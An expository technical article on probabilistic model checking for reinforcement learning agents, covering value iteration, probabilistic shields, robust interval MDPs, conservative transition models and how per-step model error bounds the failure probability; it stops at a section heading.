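# Probabilistic model checking for reinforcement learning: conservative transition models and the effect of model error on safety guarantees

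## What is checked when a reinforcement learning agent is model-checked

Probabilistic model checking is a family of algorithms that compute how likely a system with random behaviour is to satisfy a requirement written in formal logic. Engineers have applied it to communication protocols, security protocols and robot planning. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which an agent acts, the environment returns a reward and an observation, and over many episodes the agent learns a rule for choosing actions that usually maximises its expected reward.

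The main reason to combine model checking with reinforcement learning is that high reward does not imply safe behaviour. In a small example from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained on reward alone in a grid world with lava tiles reached a reasonable score but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training. Model checking can quantify such a risk, but it does so on a mathematical model of the environment in which the agent will run. Much of the research in this area concerns when a risk computed on the model also bounds the risk in the environment.

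### Agents, models and requirements

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′. Together, these distributions make up the transition model. They depend only on the current state and action, an assumption called the Markov property. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. When the robot tries to move east from one of the squares, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

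An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a distribution. Some policies also use a memory of earlier states. The policy is now often a neural network, and it keeps changing during training. The agent must also try actions whose consequences it does not yet know, so safety is a concern well before training ends.

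Temporal logic, the usual language for safety requirements, extends ordinary logic with operators such as F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). Kwiatkowska and colleagues write "no hazard until the goal" as ¬hazard U goal, which holds on a run if the robot reaches the goal and meets no hazard before then. A robot that stands still forever never crashes, but it violates this formula because it never reaches the goal. A probability operator adds a bound, so P≤0.05 [F crash] requires the probability of ever crashing to be at most 0.05. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is the failure probability, and the largest value the designer accepts is the risk threshold, p. Some papers instead bound the probability of success from below, by λ = 1 − p. The designer can also limit the requirement to a horizon of H steps, as in F≤10 crash, where H is 10.

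### Value iteration on three states

PRISM and Storm are two open-source programs that take an MDP and a formula of this kind and return a probability. A very small case is enough to show the calculation. A robot is in a corridor and can end up in one of two final states, goal or crash. It has two actions:

| Action | Stays in corridor | Reaches goal | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
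| Fast | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Value iteration, the algorithm that these programs most commonly use, gives every state a value x(s) and improves the values in rounds. The crash state keeps the value 1 and the goal keeps the value 0. The corridor starts at 0, and each round replaces its value by

$$x_{k+1}(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_k(s').$$

In the first round, the slow action gives 0.50 × 0 + 0.48 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 and the fast action gives 0.10, so the corridor's value becomes 0.02, the smaller of the two. In the second round, the slow action gives 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.03, which is again the smaller value. The third round gives 0.035. The values converge to 0.04, the solution of x = 0.02 + 0.50x, so 0.04 is the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve in this model.

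After k rounds, x is the lowest probability of crashing within k steps, so for a horizon of three steps the calculation ends after three rounds with the answer 0.035. Without a horizon, the program needs a rule for when to stop, and stopping introduces numerical error. The simplest rule is to stop once a round changes the values by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program would stop in the third round and return 0.035, which is too low. This underestimate is dangerous because a designer with a risk threshold of 0.038 would accept a robot whose failure probability in the model is 0.04.

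A small tolerance usually prevents this. According to *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), PRISM and similar tools present such results as the definitive probability because the iteration converges fast enough on most case studies. A small tolerance can fail, however, when probability moves slowly through the model. Suppose the robot has a single action, which keeps it in the corridor with probability 0.999999, crashes it with probability 0.0000004 and otherwise takes it to the goal. Its failure probability is 0.4. The first round changes the corridor's value by only 0.0000004, which is below a tolerance of one in a million, so the program stops and returns 0.0000004. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the problem also affects practical benchmarks.

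Interval iteration bounds the error by running a second sequence from above. If the corridor starts at 1, the rounds give 0.10, 0.07 and 0.055, so after three rounds the answer must lie between 0.035 and 0.055. The program continues until the gap is as small as the user wants. Rounding errors can still affect both bounds, a problem that *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) addresses. The choice of tolerance can also change the result considerably. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game in which players must harvest an orchard before a raven arrives. At Storm's default tolerance of one in a million, three algorithms give 0.6314 as the best chance of winning. With the tolerance loosened to 0.1, Storm returns 0.5815.

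### One policy or the best policy

The minimum in the formula above assumes that the robot always takes the safest action. A trained agent may do something else. Suppose its policy is to go slowly with probability 0.8 and fast with probability 0.2. Averaging the rows of the table with these weights leaves no choices open: in each step the robot stays in the corridor with probability 0.40 and crashes with probability 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. The policy has turned the MDP into a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no decisions. In general,

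$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The failure probability of this chain is 0.036/0.60 = 0.06. With a risk threshold of 0.05, then, the trained policy fails the requirement even though a policy that meets it exists. Always going fast is the worst policy, at 0.10. That figure decides the matter if the designer wants the requirement to hold for every possible policy, which is how Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verification of an MDP.

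The difference can be large in bigger models too. In the orchard game, the policy that Storm computed for winning collects all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, while the best policy for collecting cherries does so with probability 0.91. The result also depends on whether the checker receives the policy the agent will actually run. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a neural network on a wall-climbing game and checked two versions of its policy. When they kept only the network's most probable action in each state, the probability of ever colliding with a falling object was 0. When they kept every action with nonzero probability, it was 1, since even a small chance of a bad action can add up to certainty when it is repeated without a time limit.

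Fixing the policy also makes the calculation smaller, because the program only has to build the states that the policy can reach. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects Storm to reinforcement learning software. It describes an obstacle-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid with about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions. The full model was too large for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The chain for one trained policy had a million states but only 29 million transitions, and Storm could check it. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the chain was too large. Gross and Spieker's method also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

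Checking a fixed policy suits an agent that has finished training. During training, each network update makes the previous result out of date. The lowest achievable failure probability is more useful then, because it does not depend on what the agent has learned.

### Shields

A shield is a filter that stops an agent from taking actions judged too risky. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning in a version without probabilities. Its running example is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield is computed from a game between the controller and an environment that may do anything the model permits. Since an open valve can add 6 litres before it may close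 again, the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative with respect to the real MDP, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the real system that bears on safety. In the game they construct, the controller wins if the environment ever does something the model excludes, and the guarantee no longer applies.

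In many settings no action is entirely safe, so the shield has to work with probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses the best-policy values for this. For each action, a model checker computes the probability of failure if the agent takes that action now and the safest available actions from then on. In the corridor, this probability is 0.04 for going slowly and 0.10 for going fast. The shield compares actions with each other rather than with an absolute risk threshold, which would block going fast if set at 0.05. It allows an action if its failure probability, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no larger than that of the safest action. Going fast is therefore allowed only if δ is 0.4 or less.

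The relative rule always allows the safest action, so the agent can always act. An absolute threshold can rule out every action, as it does in the corridor at p = 0.03, so shields that use one need a fallback. When no action meets the threshold, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action within a margin κ of the safest one. With κ = 0.01, the robot may only go slowly. The fallback lets the agent keep acting, but at a risk above the designer's threshold.

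Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, with a horizon of ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the share of training games the agent won rose from 0.04 to 0.84. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the share stayed at 0, although the average score improved. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the agent from being encircled.

Filtering each decision separately can let risk accumulate, even if the model has no errors. The value of an action assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield does not force it to. Suppose a route has ten junctions, each offering a safe turn and a shortcut with a 1 percent risk of a crash. Every shortcut passes a risk threshold of 2 percent, but an agent that takes every shortcut has a crash probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. Jansen and colleagues discuss a stricter rule,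 which assumes the worst decisions afterwards. In the corridor, however, this rule gives the slow action a value of 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.07, because the robot may stay where it is and then go fast. At a threshold of 0.05, neither action passes.

Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield for probabilistic safety can both guarantee the threshold and allow everything that some safe policy would do. A shield that allows all of this can therefore miss the threshold even when the model is exactly right.

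### The true system, the model and the policy

All of these calculations use a model, a requirement and, where the designer fixes one, a policy. They do not use the true system, the environment in which the agent will run. In COOL-MC, for example, the user supplies one environment for training and a second, formal model for checking, and the tool assumes no formal relation between them. Gross and colleagues trained a network for 100,000 episodes in a simulator of a slippery frozen lake. Storm then calculated, on a separate model with 17 states, that the trained agent falls into the water with probability 0.18. This figure applies to the simulator to the extent that the 17-state model describes it correctly.

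Some models are written by hand, in PRISM's own language or in Python. Volk and colleagues built theirs from the board game's rule book, which fixes every probability exactly. Exact probabilities are rarely available for a robot. When a simulator already exists, software can derive the model from it, as in the lava world of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Models can also be estimated from data. Jansen and colleagues counted how often each ghost took each turn, given roughly where the player was, and used the frequencies as probabilities. More recent work also records how uncertain such estimates are. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* runs PRISM on learned interval MDPs, which give a lower and an upper bound for each probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a robust MDP, which allows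 more general sets of distributions.

The result can be wrong for several reasons. Numerical error in the solver makes the returned figure differ from the model's failure probability. The transition probabilities can be misestimated. In the orchard game, if the probability of each die outcome varies by up to 1/36 around 1/6, the best chance of winning can fall from 0.63 to 0.43 or rise to 0.80. The states can be too coarse, so that the model assigns the same risk to positions close to a wall and far from it. A transition can be missing. If the designer of the corridor model overlooks the 0.02 chance of crashing at low speed, value iteration returns a failure probability of 0 at any tolerance. Finally, the model can lack a state variable, such as the robot's brake temperature, and then no single probability of stopping in time is correct, however much data the engineer collects.

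## When a bound computed on a model holds for the true system

The corridor calculation assumed that its table of probabilities was correct. For a real robot these probabilities are estimates, and an engineer who reports a failure probability of 0.04 needs a reason to think that the robot will not do worse. The usual reason is that the model is conservative. The proof that a conservative model gives a valid bound is short, but it is harder to find a model that is conservative in the right way and still lets some useful policy pass the safety check.

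### Conservative models and containment

Let P* be the transition model of the true system, and let F(π, P) be the failure probability of policy π under transition model P. An analysis can cover a whole set 𝒫 of transition models. Its result for a policy is then the worst case over the set,

$$\overline{F}(\pi)=\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}F(\pi,P),$$

where sup, the supremum, plays the role of a maximum. The set is conservative for a requirement and a class of policies if F̄(π) ≥ F(π, P*) for every policy π in the class. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which 𝒫 has a single member.

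Nobody can check this inequality directly, because P* is unknown, but an engineer can often argue for containment, which means that P* is a member of 𝒫. Containment implies conservatism because, for any policy π, F̄(π) is by definition at least as large as F(π, P) for every P in 𝒫. Since P* is one of these models, F(π, P*) ≤ F̄(π). So if the worst case F̄(π) does not exceed the risk threshold p, neither does the true failure probability.

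The proof holds for any policy, including one that is random, has memory or is a partly trained neural network. It also holds for any requirement, so a set that contains the true model is conservative for all of them, provided that the engineer recomputes the worst case for each one. The proof assumes that the true system is an MDP with the same states and actions as the model. If the model leaves out a relevant state variable, such as the brake temperature, there may be no true model P* for the set to contain.

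The argument also applies to a policy that the analysis selects. If π̂ has the lowest worst-case failure probability of all policies, its true failure probability is still at most F̄(π̂). An exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers the version for random data, in which the probability that the selected policy meets its worst-case guarantee is at least the probability that the set contains the true model. So if a procedure's sets contain the true model 95 percent of the time, its bounds are valid at least 95 percent of the time.

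Containment requires no assumption about which members of the set are likely. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, contrasts this "set-bounded" uncertainty with stochastic uncertainty, where a probability distribution describes the unknown parameters. With such a distribution, an engineer can ask for a guarantee that covers most parameter values. That may suit the owner of a large fleet of robots, but it gives less assurance to someone near a robot with unusual parameters.

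### The robust Bellman equation

An interval contains infinitely many probabilities, so no program can compute the worst case by trying every member of the set. If the set lists the allowed distributions separately for each state and action, however, value iteration needs only one change. Write 𝒫(s, a) for the distributions allowed after action a in state s. The lowest worst-case failure probability satisfies x(s) = 1 in unsafe states and, in all others,

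$$x(s)=\min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,x(s').$$

This is the robust Bellman equation for a failure probability. For a fixed memoryless policy, the minimum becomes an average weighted by π(a | s). With an infinite horizon, the equation can have several solutions, and the failure probability is the smallest of them. Researchers usually describe the equation as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the distribution. The adversary is a mathematical device and does not imply that the environment is hostile.

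The inner maximum is easy to compute when the set consists of intervals. Suppose that an action can lead to three next states:

| Next state | Failure value | Point estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.90 | [0.85, 0.95] | 0.85 |
| Detour | 0.1 | 0.08 | [0.04, 0.12] | 0.12 |
| Crash | 1 | 0.02 | [0.01, 0.03] | 0.03 |

Under the point estimates, the action's failure probability is 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.028. The worst-case calculation first assigns every next state its lower bound. These bounds add up to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 goes to the most dangerous states first, up to each state's upper bound. Crash gets 0.02, which raises it to 0.03, and detour gets the other 0.08, which raises it to 0.12. Safe stays at 0.85. The worst-case failure probability is therefore 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.042, which exceeds a risk threshold of 0.03 even though the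 point estimates give a value below it.

No allowed distribution does worse, because any other one moves probability from a more dangerous state to a less dangerous one. The same procedure in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.014. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, some of them may not reach their upper bounds. If the lower bound for safe were 0.87, only 0.08 would remain to distribute. Crash would still reach 0.03, but detour would stop at 0.10 and the worst case would be 0.040.

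The procedure needs the next states in order of failure value, but these values are unknown when value iteration starts. Givan, Leach and Dean solved this problem in the 1990s for bounded-parameter MDPs, which the software paper *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) calls by their newer name, interval MDPs. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), the online edition of a 1990s paper, describes the algorithm. The algorithm sorts the states by their current estimates, picks the worst distribution for that order, performs one round of ordinary value iteration and then sorts again. The paper proves that the estimates converge, at each state, to lower and upper bounds on the optimal value over all the MDPs in the family.

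*Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed the theory for more general sets. Only the inner maximisation in the recursion changes. A common choice of set contains every distribution within a certain distance of an estimate. According to Grand-Clément, efficient methods exist for several measures of distance, including the sum of absolute differences and the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

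As in ordinary value iteration, stopping robust value iteration early can give a result that is too low. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, uses a condition that makes an upper bound easy to check. A function β is inductive if it equals 1 in unsafe states and one round of robust value iteration does not raise it anywhere. Every inductive function is an upper bound on the lowest worst-case failure probability, however it was found. In the corridor with exact probabilities, for a guess of 0.05, the slow action gives 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.045, which is no larger than the guess, so 0.05 is a valid bound. A guess of 0.035 gives 0.0375 and fails the check. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead adapts interval iteration and solves the inner problem separately for the lower and upper values.

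### Why one pessimistic parameter is seldom enough

Picking a pessimistic value for each uncertain quantity and checking a single MDP is simpler, but it works only if the same value is the worst one everywhere, which is often not the case.

A car will reach a pedestrian crossing in one step. A pedestrian on the kerb steps into the lane with probability q, and a pedestrian already in the lane leaves it with probability q, which is higher for faster walkers. The car hits anyone who is in the lane when it arrives, so the probability of a collision is q if the pedestrian starts on the kerb and 1 − q if the pedestrian starts in the lane. Suppose that q lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A model with fast pedestrians, q = 0.7, gives a collision probability of 0.3 for someone who starts in the lane, although the true probability could be 0.7. A model with slow pedestrians, q = 0.3, gives the same underestimate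 for someone who starts on the kerb. The middle value, 0.5, can be too low for either starting position. Grand-Clément constructs an example with the same structure, in which one parameter governs the transitions out of two states and its worst value is 1 for the first state and 0 for the second.

The worst-case transition probability can also depend on the policy. Suppose a junction sends a robot onto the left road with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise onto the right. One policy crashes with probability 0.10 on the left road and never on the right. A second policy has the reverse risks. For the first policy, the worst model sends the robot left with probability 0.6 and gives a failure probability of 0.06. In that same model, the second policy has a failure probability of 0.04, but its true failure probability could also be 0.06. A model that was conservative for an earlier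 policy may therefore be too optimistic for the current one, which is a practical problem for an agent that is still learning.

Finally, a model can be conservative for one requirement and not for another. In the corridor example, suppose the engineer raises the crash probability of the slow action from 0.02 to 0.03 as a precaution, but also lowers the probability of staying in place from 0.50 to 0.40, which leaves 0.57 for reaching the goal. For a robot that always goes slowly, the probability of eventually crashing is then 0.03/0.60 = 0.05 in the model and 0.04 in the true system, so the model is conservative for the requirement never to crash. It is not conservative for the requirement to reach the goal within three steps, because it makes the robot faster than it really is. The probability of missing that deadline is 0.11 in the model and 0.16 in the true system.

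A set of models avoids these problems because the worst member can differ from one policy or requirement to the next. The engineer only has to justify the claim that the true probabilities lie in the set.

### The cost of letting the adversary choose separately

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is correct if the uncertainty set allows every combination of these choices, a property called rectangularity. Interval MDPs are rectangular by construction, but the crossing is not if a single value of q describes the pedestrian both on the kerb and in the lane.

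The analyst can still treat the crossing as rectangular by allowing a separate q for each position. The enlarged set contains all the original models, so containment still holds and the bound remains valid, but it is looser. Suppose the pedestrian is equally likely to be on the kerb or in the lane. With one shared q, the probability of a collision is 0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5, whatever the walking speed. The rectangular analysis uses q = 0.7 on the kerb and q = 0.3 in the lane, which gives 0.7. At a risk threshold of 0.6, it would reject a system that meets the requirement under every model in the original set.

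For rectangular sets that are also convex, Grand-Clément proves that one member is the worst case for every policy with the best guarantee. His results concern discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, rather than failure probabilities. This pessimistic model is assembled state by state, so in the crossing example its pedestrian walks quickly on the kerb and slowly in the lane. The theorem covers only the policies with the best guarantee, and a different policy can have a different worst case, as the junction example showed.

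Sharing a parameter between two actions in the same state can also matter. For example, suppose a pedestrian steps left with an unknown probability and right otherwise, while a robot must swerve left or right and crashes if both choose the same side. If the adversary may pick a new probability for each of the robot's actions, both actions have a worst-case crash probability of 1. If one probability applies to both actions, the robot can choose by a fair coin toss and crash with probability 0.5, whatever the pedestrian does. The first kind of uncertainty set is called (s, a)-rectangular and the second s-rectangular. Under s-rectangularity, the best guarantee may require a random policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the optimal policy takes the first of two actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the (s, a)-rectangular version, so their shields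 cannot use a link between actions.

Some rectangular models also let the adversary choose a new distribution at every visit to the same state, even if the unknown quantity, such as the friction of a floor, never changes. For a policy without memory, this extra freedom need not make the bound worse. Grand-Clément explains this by treating the adversary's problem as an MDP whose actions are the allowed distributions. For discounted rewards, this MDP has an optimal solution that makes the same choice at every visit to a state. With a finite horizon, the worst distribution can depend on how many steps remain.

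In the extreme case, the interval for every transition in the model runs from 0 to 1. The adversary can then produce any behaviour in the transition graph, and the analysis becomes a game like the one behind the water-tank shield. In the corridor, the adversary could make the robot crash immediately at either speed. Probability bounds are therefore useful only if they are narrow enough to exclude such behaviour.

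Researchers accept these drawbacks mainly because the alternative can be very hard to compute. Grand-Clément proves, adapting a proof by Goh and colleagues, that evaluating even a fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets, so no efficient method is known that works in every case. In the proof, an adversary assigns probabilities to the edges of a graph. The probabilities leaving each node must add up to 1, and so must those entering it. The adversary tries to return the system to its starting node as rarely as possible. It does best exactly when it can follow a tour that visits every node once before returning, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic hard problem. The rule about incoming probabilities breaks rectangularity because a choice at one node restricts the choices at others.

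The hardness result is about the worst instances, and practical sets may be easier. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that a reduction of this kind needs a very large uncertainty set. When the set has a single, small limit on the overall deviation from an estimate, the paper informally compares the problem to a knapsack problem with a small budget, which is much easier. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes an intermediate kind of set for cases where the transition probabilities are related across some states but not all. For the crossing, such a set might remove some of the unnecessary pessimism, but the engineer would have to justify the assumed relation as well as the bounds.

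### A soundness theorem for shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the containment argument to agents that learn behind a shield. Their first theorem concerns a robust MDP whose uncertainty set is given. If β is an inductive function whose value in the initial state is at most p, then the shield computed from β always leaves the agent a permitted choice, and every policy that obeys the shield has a failure probability of at most p against every adversary. This bound rules out the build-up of risk that can occur when a shield checks each action separately.

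The shield achieves this with a violation budget, which starts at p and tracks how much failure probability the agent may still use. The shield permits only choices for which the worst-case expected budget after the next step is no higher than the current budget. It also never lets the budget fall below β. Since β equals 1 in an unsafe state, the budget must be 1 whenever a failure occurs.

If the process stops at the first failure or after n steps, whichever comes first, the expected budget at that moment is still at most p, because no step can raise it on average. The expected budget is also at least the probability of failing within n steps, because the budget is 1 at a failure and never negative. The probability of failing within n steps is therefore at most p. Since this is true for every n, the probability of ever failing is also at most p. The proof does not require the agent to act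 as safely as possible after a risky choice.

The third theorem extends this result to an unknown true system, assuming that the learned set contains the true transition probabilities. The true system is then the case where the adversary always picks the true distribution. The first theorem holds against every adversary, including this one, so every policy that obeys the shield meets the threshold in the true system.

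The shield may use a finite abstraction while the agent runs in a system with far more states, possibly infinitely many. The learned set describes only how the system moves between groups of states. The proof therefore uses a second robust MDP on the full state space, which takes the probabilities of moving between groups from the learned set and the distribution within each group from the true system. The true system is a member of this larger model, so the first theorem applies. Computing the larger model would require the unknown probabilities, but nobody has to compute it.

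This construction requires all states in a group to have the same labels and actions and exactly the same probabilities of moving to each group. Two positions that differ only in wall colour usually meet this condition. A coarse grid over a continuous space usually does not, so it needs additional error bounds. The assumption that the learned set contains the true probabilities holds only with the confidence of the learning method. If the samples produce a set that excludes the true probabilities, the theorem gives no guarantee.

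### Whether conservatism is necessary

Alshiekh and colleagues required a conservative model for their shields. The theorems show that a conservative model is sufficient for the safety guarantees to hold, but leave open whether it is necessary.

A set can be conservative without containing the true model. In the interval example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.95 for safe, 0.02 for detour and 0.03 for crash. The detour probability lies outside its interval, so the set does not contain the true model. But the true failure probability is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.032, so the computed bound of 0.042 still holds. The bound can therefore hold more often than the set contains the true model, which is why the exercise on random data gives an inequality.

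A guarantee can also be true when the model is not conservative. If the failure probability computed from point estimates is 0.028 and the true probability is 0.029, the model underestimates the risk, but the system still meets a threshold of 0.03. However, an engineer who has only the estimate cannot tell this case from one in which the true probability is 0.042, which exceeds the threshold.

A known error bound can justify applying a model's result to the true system. Suppose the failure probability in an ordinary model, F̂(π), differs from the true one, F(π, P*), by at most ε. Then F̂(π) ≤ p − ε implies F(π, P*) ≤ p. The model may underestimate the risk, as long as the engineer leaves a margin of at least ε. In the interval example, the failure probability ranges from 0.014 to 0.042, so it is always within 0.014 of the point estimate, 0.028. An engineer who knew only the estimate and this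 error bound would add them to get 0.042, the same result as the worst-case analysis.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound of this type as a step towards a result about reward. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the true distribution and any member of the learned set, over all states and actions. For a finite system whose learned models all have the true transition graph, and for a restricted class of policies, the probability of satisfying the requirement changes by at most η × H_max, where H_max bounds the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled. Their general formula for H_max can give enormous values. For a model the size of the corridor, with three states, a two-state automaton to track the requirement and a smallest transition probability of 0.02, it gives about 94 billion steps. A robot that always goes slowly leaves the corridor after two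 steps on average, so the resulting error bound is correct but far too loose to justify any practical margin.

Whether the "only if" claim is true depends on what "conservative" describes. If it describes the number that the engineer compares with the threshold, the claim is true, because any valid inference from the model needs an upper bound on the true risk. An analysis with a margin is conservative in this sense, since F̂(π) + ε is never below the true failure probability. If "conservative" describes the transition model, as it does here, the claim is false. Safety requires only one half of the two-sided bound, namely that the true risk exceeds the computed risk by at most ε. The other half limits how often the engineer rejects an acceptable policy.

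Without a conservative model or a known error bound, the model check cannot show that the true system is safe, even if it is. The engineer could instead estimate the failure probability by running the finished policy many times in the true system, but this would risk causing the failures that the model was supposed to predict.

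## How model error accumulates and how a risk threshold can absorb it

If an engineer knows how far a model's failure probability can be from the true one, keeping the model's probability at least that far below the risk threshold guarantees that the true probability doesn't exceed the threshold. However, measurements and approximations usually bound the error in individual one-step transition probabilities. Over a run of many steps, small errors in these probabilities can add up to a large error in the failure probability.

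### Two runs that stay together

Total variation distance measures the model's error in one step. It is 1 minus the overlap between the estimated and true distributions. To compute the overlap, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each next state and add these up. In the interval example, the point estimates were 0.90 for safe, 0.08 for detour and 0.02 for crash. If the true probabilities are 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, the overlap is 0.85 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.95 and the distance is 0.05. Below, ε is an upper bound on this distance over all states and actions.

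Suppose two copies of a robot start in the same state and follow the same policy, one in the model and one in the true system. As long as their histories are identical, they can use the same random draw to pick an action. They can also share the draw of the next state as far as the two distributions overlap. In the example, one draw sends both copies to safe with probability 0.85, to detour with probability 0.08 and to crash with probability 0.02. With the remaining probability of 0.05, the model's copy goes to safe while the other goes to detour or crash. This construction is called a coupling, and each copy, viewed by itself, still moves with the probabilities of its own system.

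Copies that are still together stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − ε, so they are together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. While they are together, either both have failed or neither has. The two failure probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the copies separate. Writing F̂_H(π) for the probability of failing within H steps in the model and F_H(π) for the same probability in the true system,

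$$|\hat F_H(\pi)-F_H(\pi)|\ \le\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\ \le\ H\varepsilon.$$

The simpler bound, Hε, holds because the copies separate at each step with probability at most ε and there are H steps. Like containment, it holds for any kind of policy, since the argument only requires both copies to run the same policy.

The exponential bound is the tightest possible when only ε and H are known. Suppose the model never leaves some state, while the true system moves from it to an unsafe state with probability ε at each step. The failure probability is 0 in the model and exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H in the true system. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a similar pair of two-state models to show that their bound on reward is tight. They track the overlap between the two distributions over states and prove that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 −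 ε of it. Adding distances instead gives the linear bound, which eventually exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the linear bound is 100 percent and the exponential bound is 63 percent.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning researchers call a result of this kind a simulation lemma. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the original while studying agents that explore an unknown MDP and learn to act almost optimally in it. The lemma compares a policy's value, meaning its expected discounted reward, in two MDPs. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1.

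If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are correct, the standard form of the lemma limits the error in value to γε/(1 − γ)². The maximum value is 1/(1 − γ), so the error is at most γε/(1 − γ) times the maximum, with 1/(1 − γ) taking the place of the horizon. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, this limit is 198 percent of the maximum. The tight bound that Lobel and Parr prove gives 66 percent.

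Another version of the bound, in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), has twice the constant but averages the total variation distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The coupling argument allows the same averaging for failure probabilities. An engineer with a separate error bound for each state and action can use the model checker to compute the expected sum of these bounds along a run, then use the result in place of Hε. Poorly measured states then add little to the total if the policy rarely visits them.

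Kearns and Singh originally limited the error in each transition probability rather than the distance between whole distributions. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape ($E^4$)* (2021) extends this form of the lemma to safety costs. To keep reward and cost within a given tolerance over T steps in a model with S states, its proof requires the error in each transition probability to be of the order of (tolerance/(STG))², where G is the largest total reward or cost. With 100 states, 50 steps, a tolerance of 0.05 and G = 1, this is about one in ten billion, ignoring a constant factor. For a failure probability, the coupling argument needs only a total variation distance of 0.001, which is ensured if each of the 100 probabilities is accurate to within 0.00002. Applying the $E^4$ requirement to a failure probability would therefore mean collecting far more data than the guarantee needs.

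Without discounting, the error in total reward can grow with the square of the horizon H, because a mistake in an early step can lose the reward of all later steps. If the model error per step is at most ε, the usual bound is εH(H − 1)/2. A run can fail only once, so the error in the failure probability grows at most linearly, with a bound of εH. The reward bound divided by the number of steps is about εH/2, half the bound on the failure probability.

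This factor of two affects a proof in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), which presents a shield that can work with a model estimated from data. The shield looks H* steps ahead and subtracts a margin m from its threshold. The proof requires the total variation distance at each step to be at most ε = m/H*, so the margin is H*ε, as in the coupling argument. But the proof then bounds the difference between the computed and true failure probabilities by m/2, because it averages the error over the initial segments of a run, of every length. That average suits a reward given at each step, but whether a run has failed within H* steps depends on the whole run. With H* = 50 and ε = 0.001, the margin is 0.05 and the proof's bound is 0.025, but the leaking state described above produces a difference of 0.049.

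The shield's rule is still sound if the checker computes the probability in the model exactly, since the shield subtracts all of m. Goodall and Belardinelli also allow the checker to estimate the probability from simulated runs of the model, and they reserve the other half of m for the sampling error. The total error can then reach 1.5m. Requiring a model error of at most m/(2H*) per step would repair the proof.

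### Subtracting the error from the threshold
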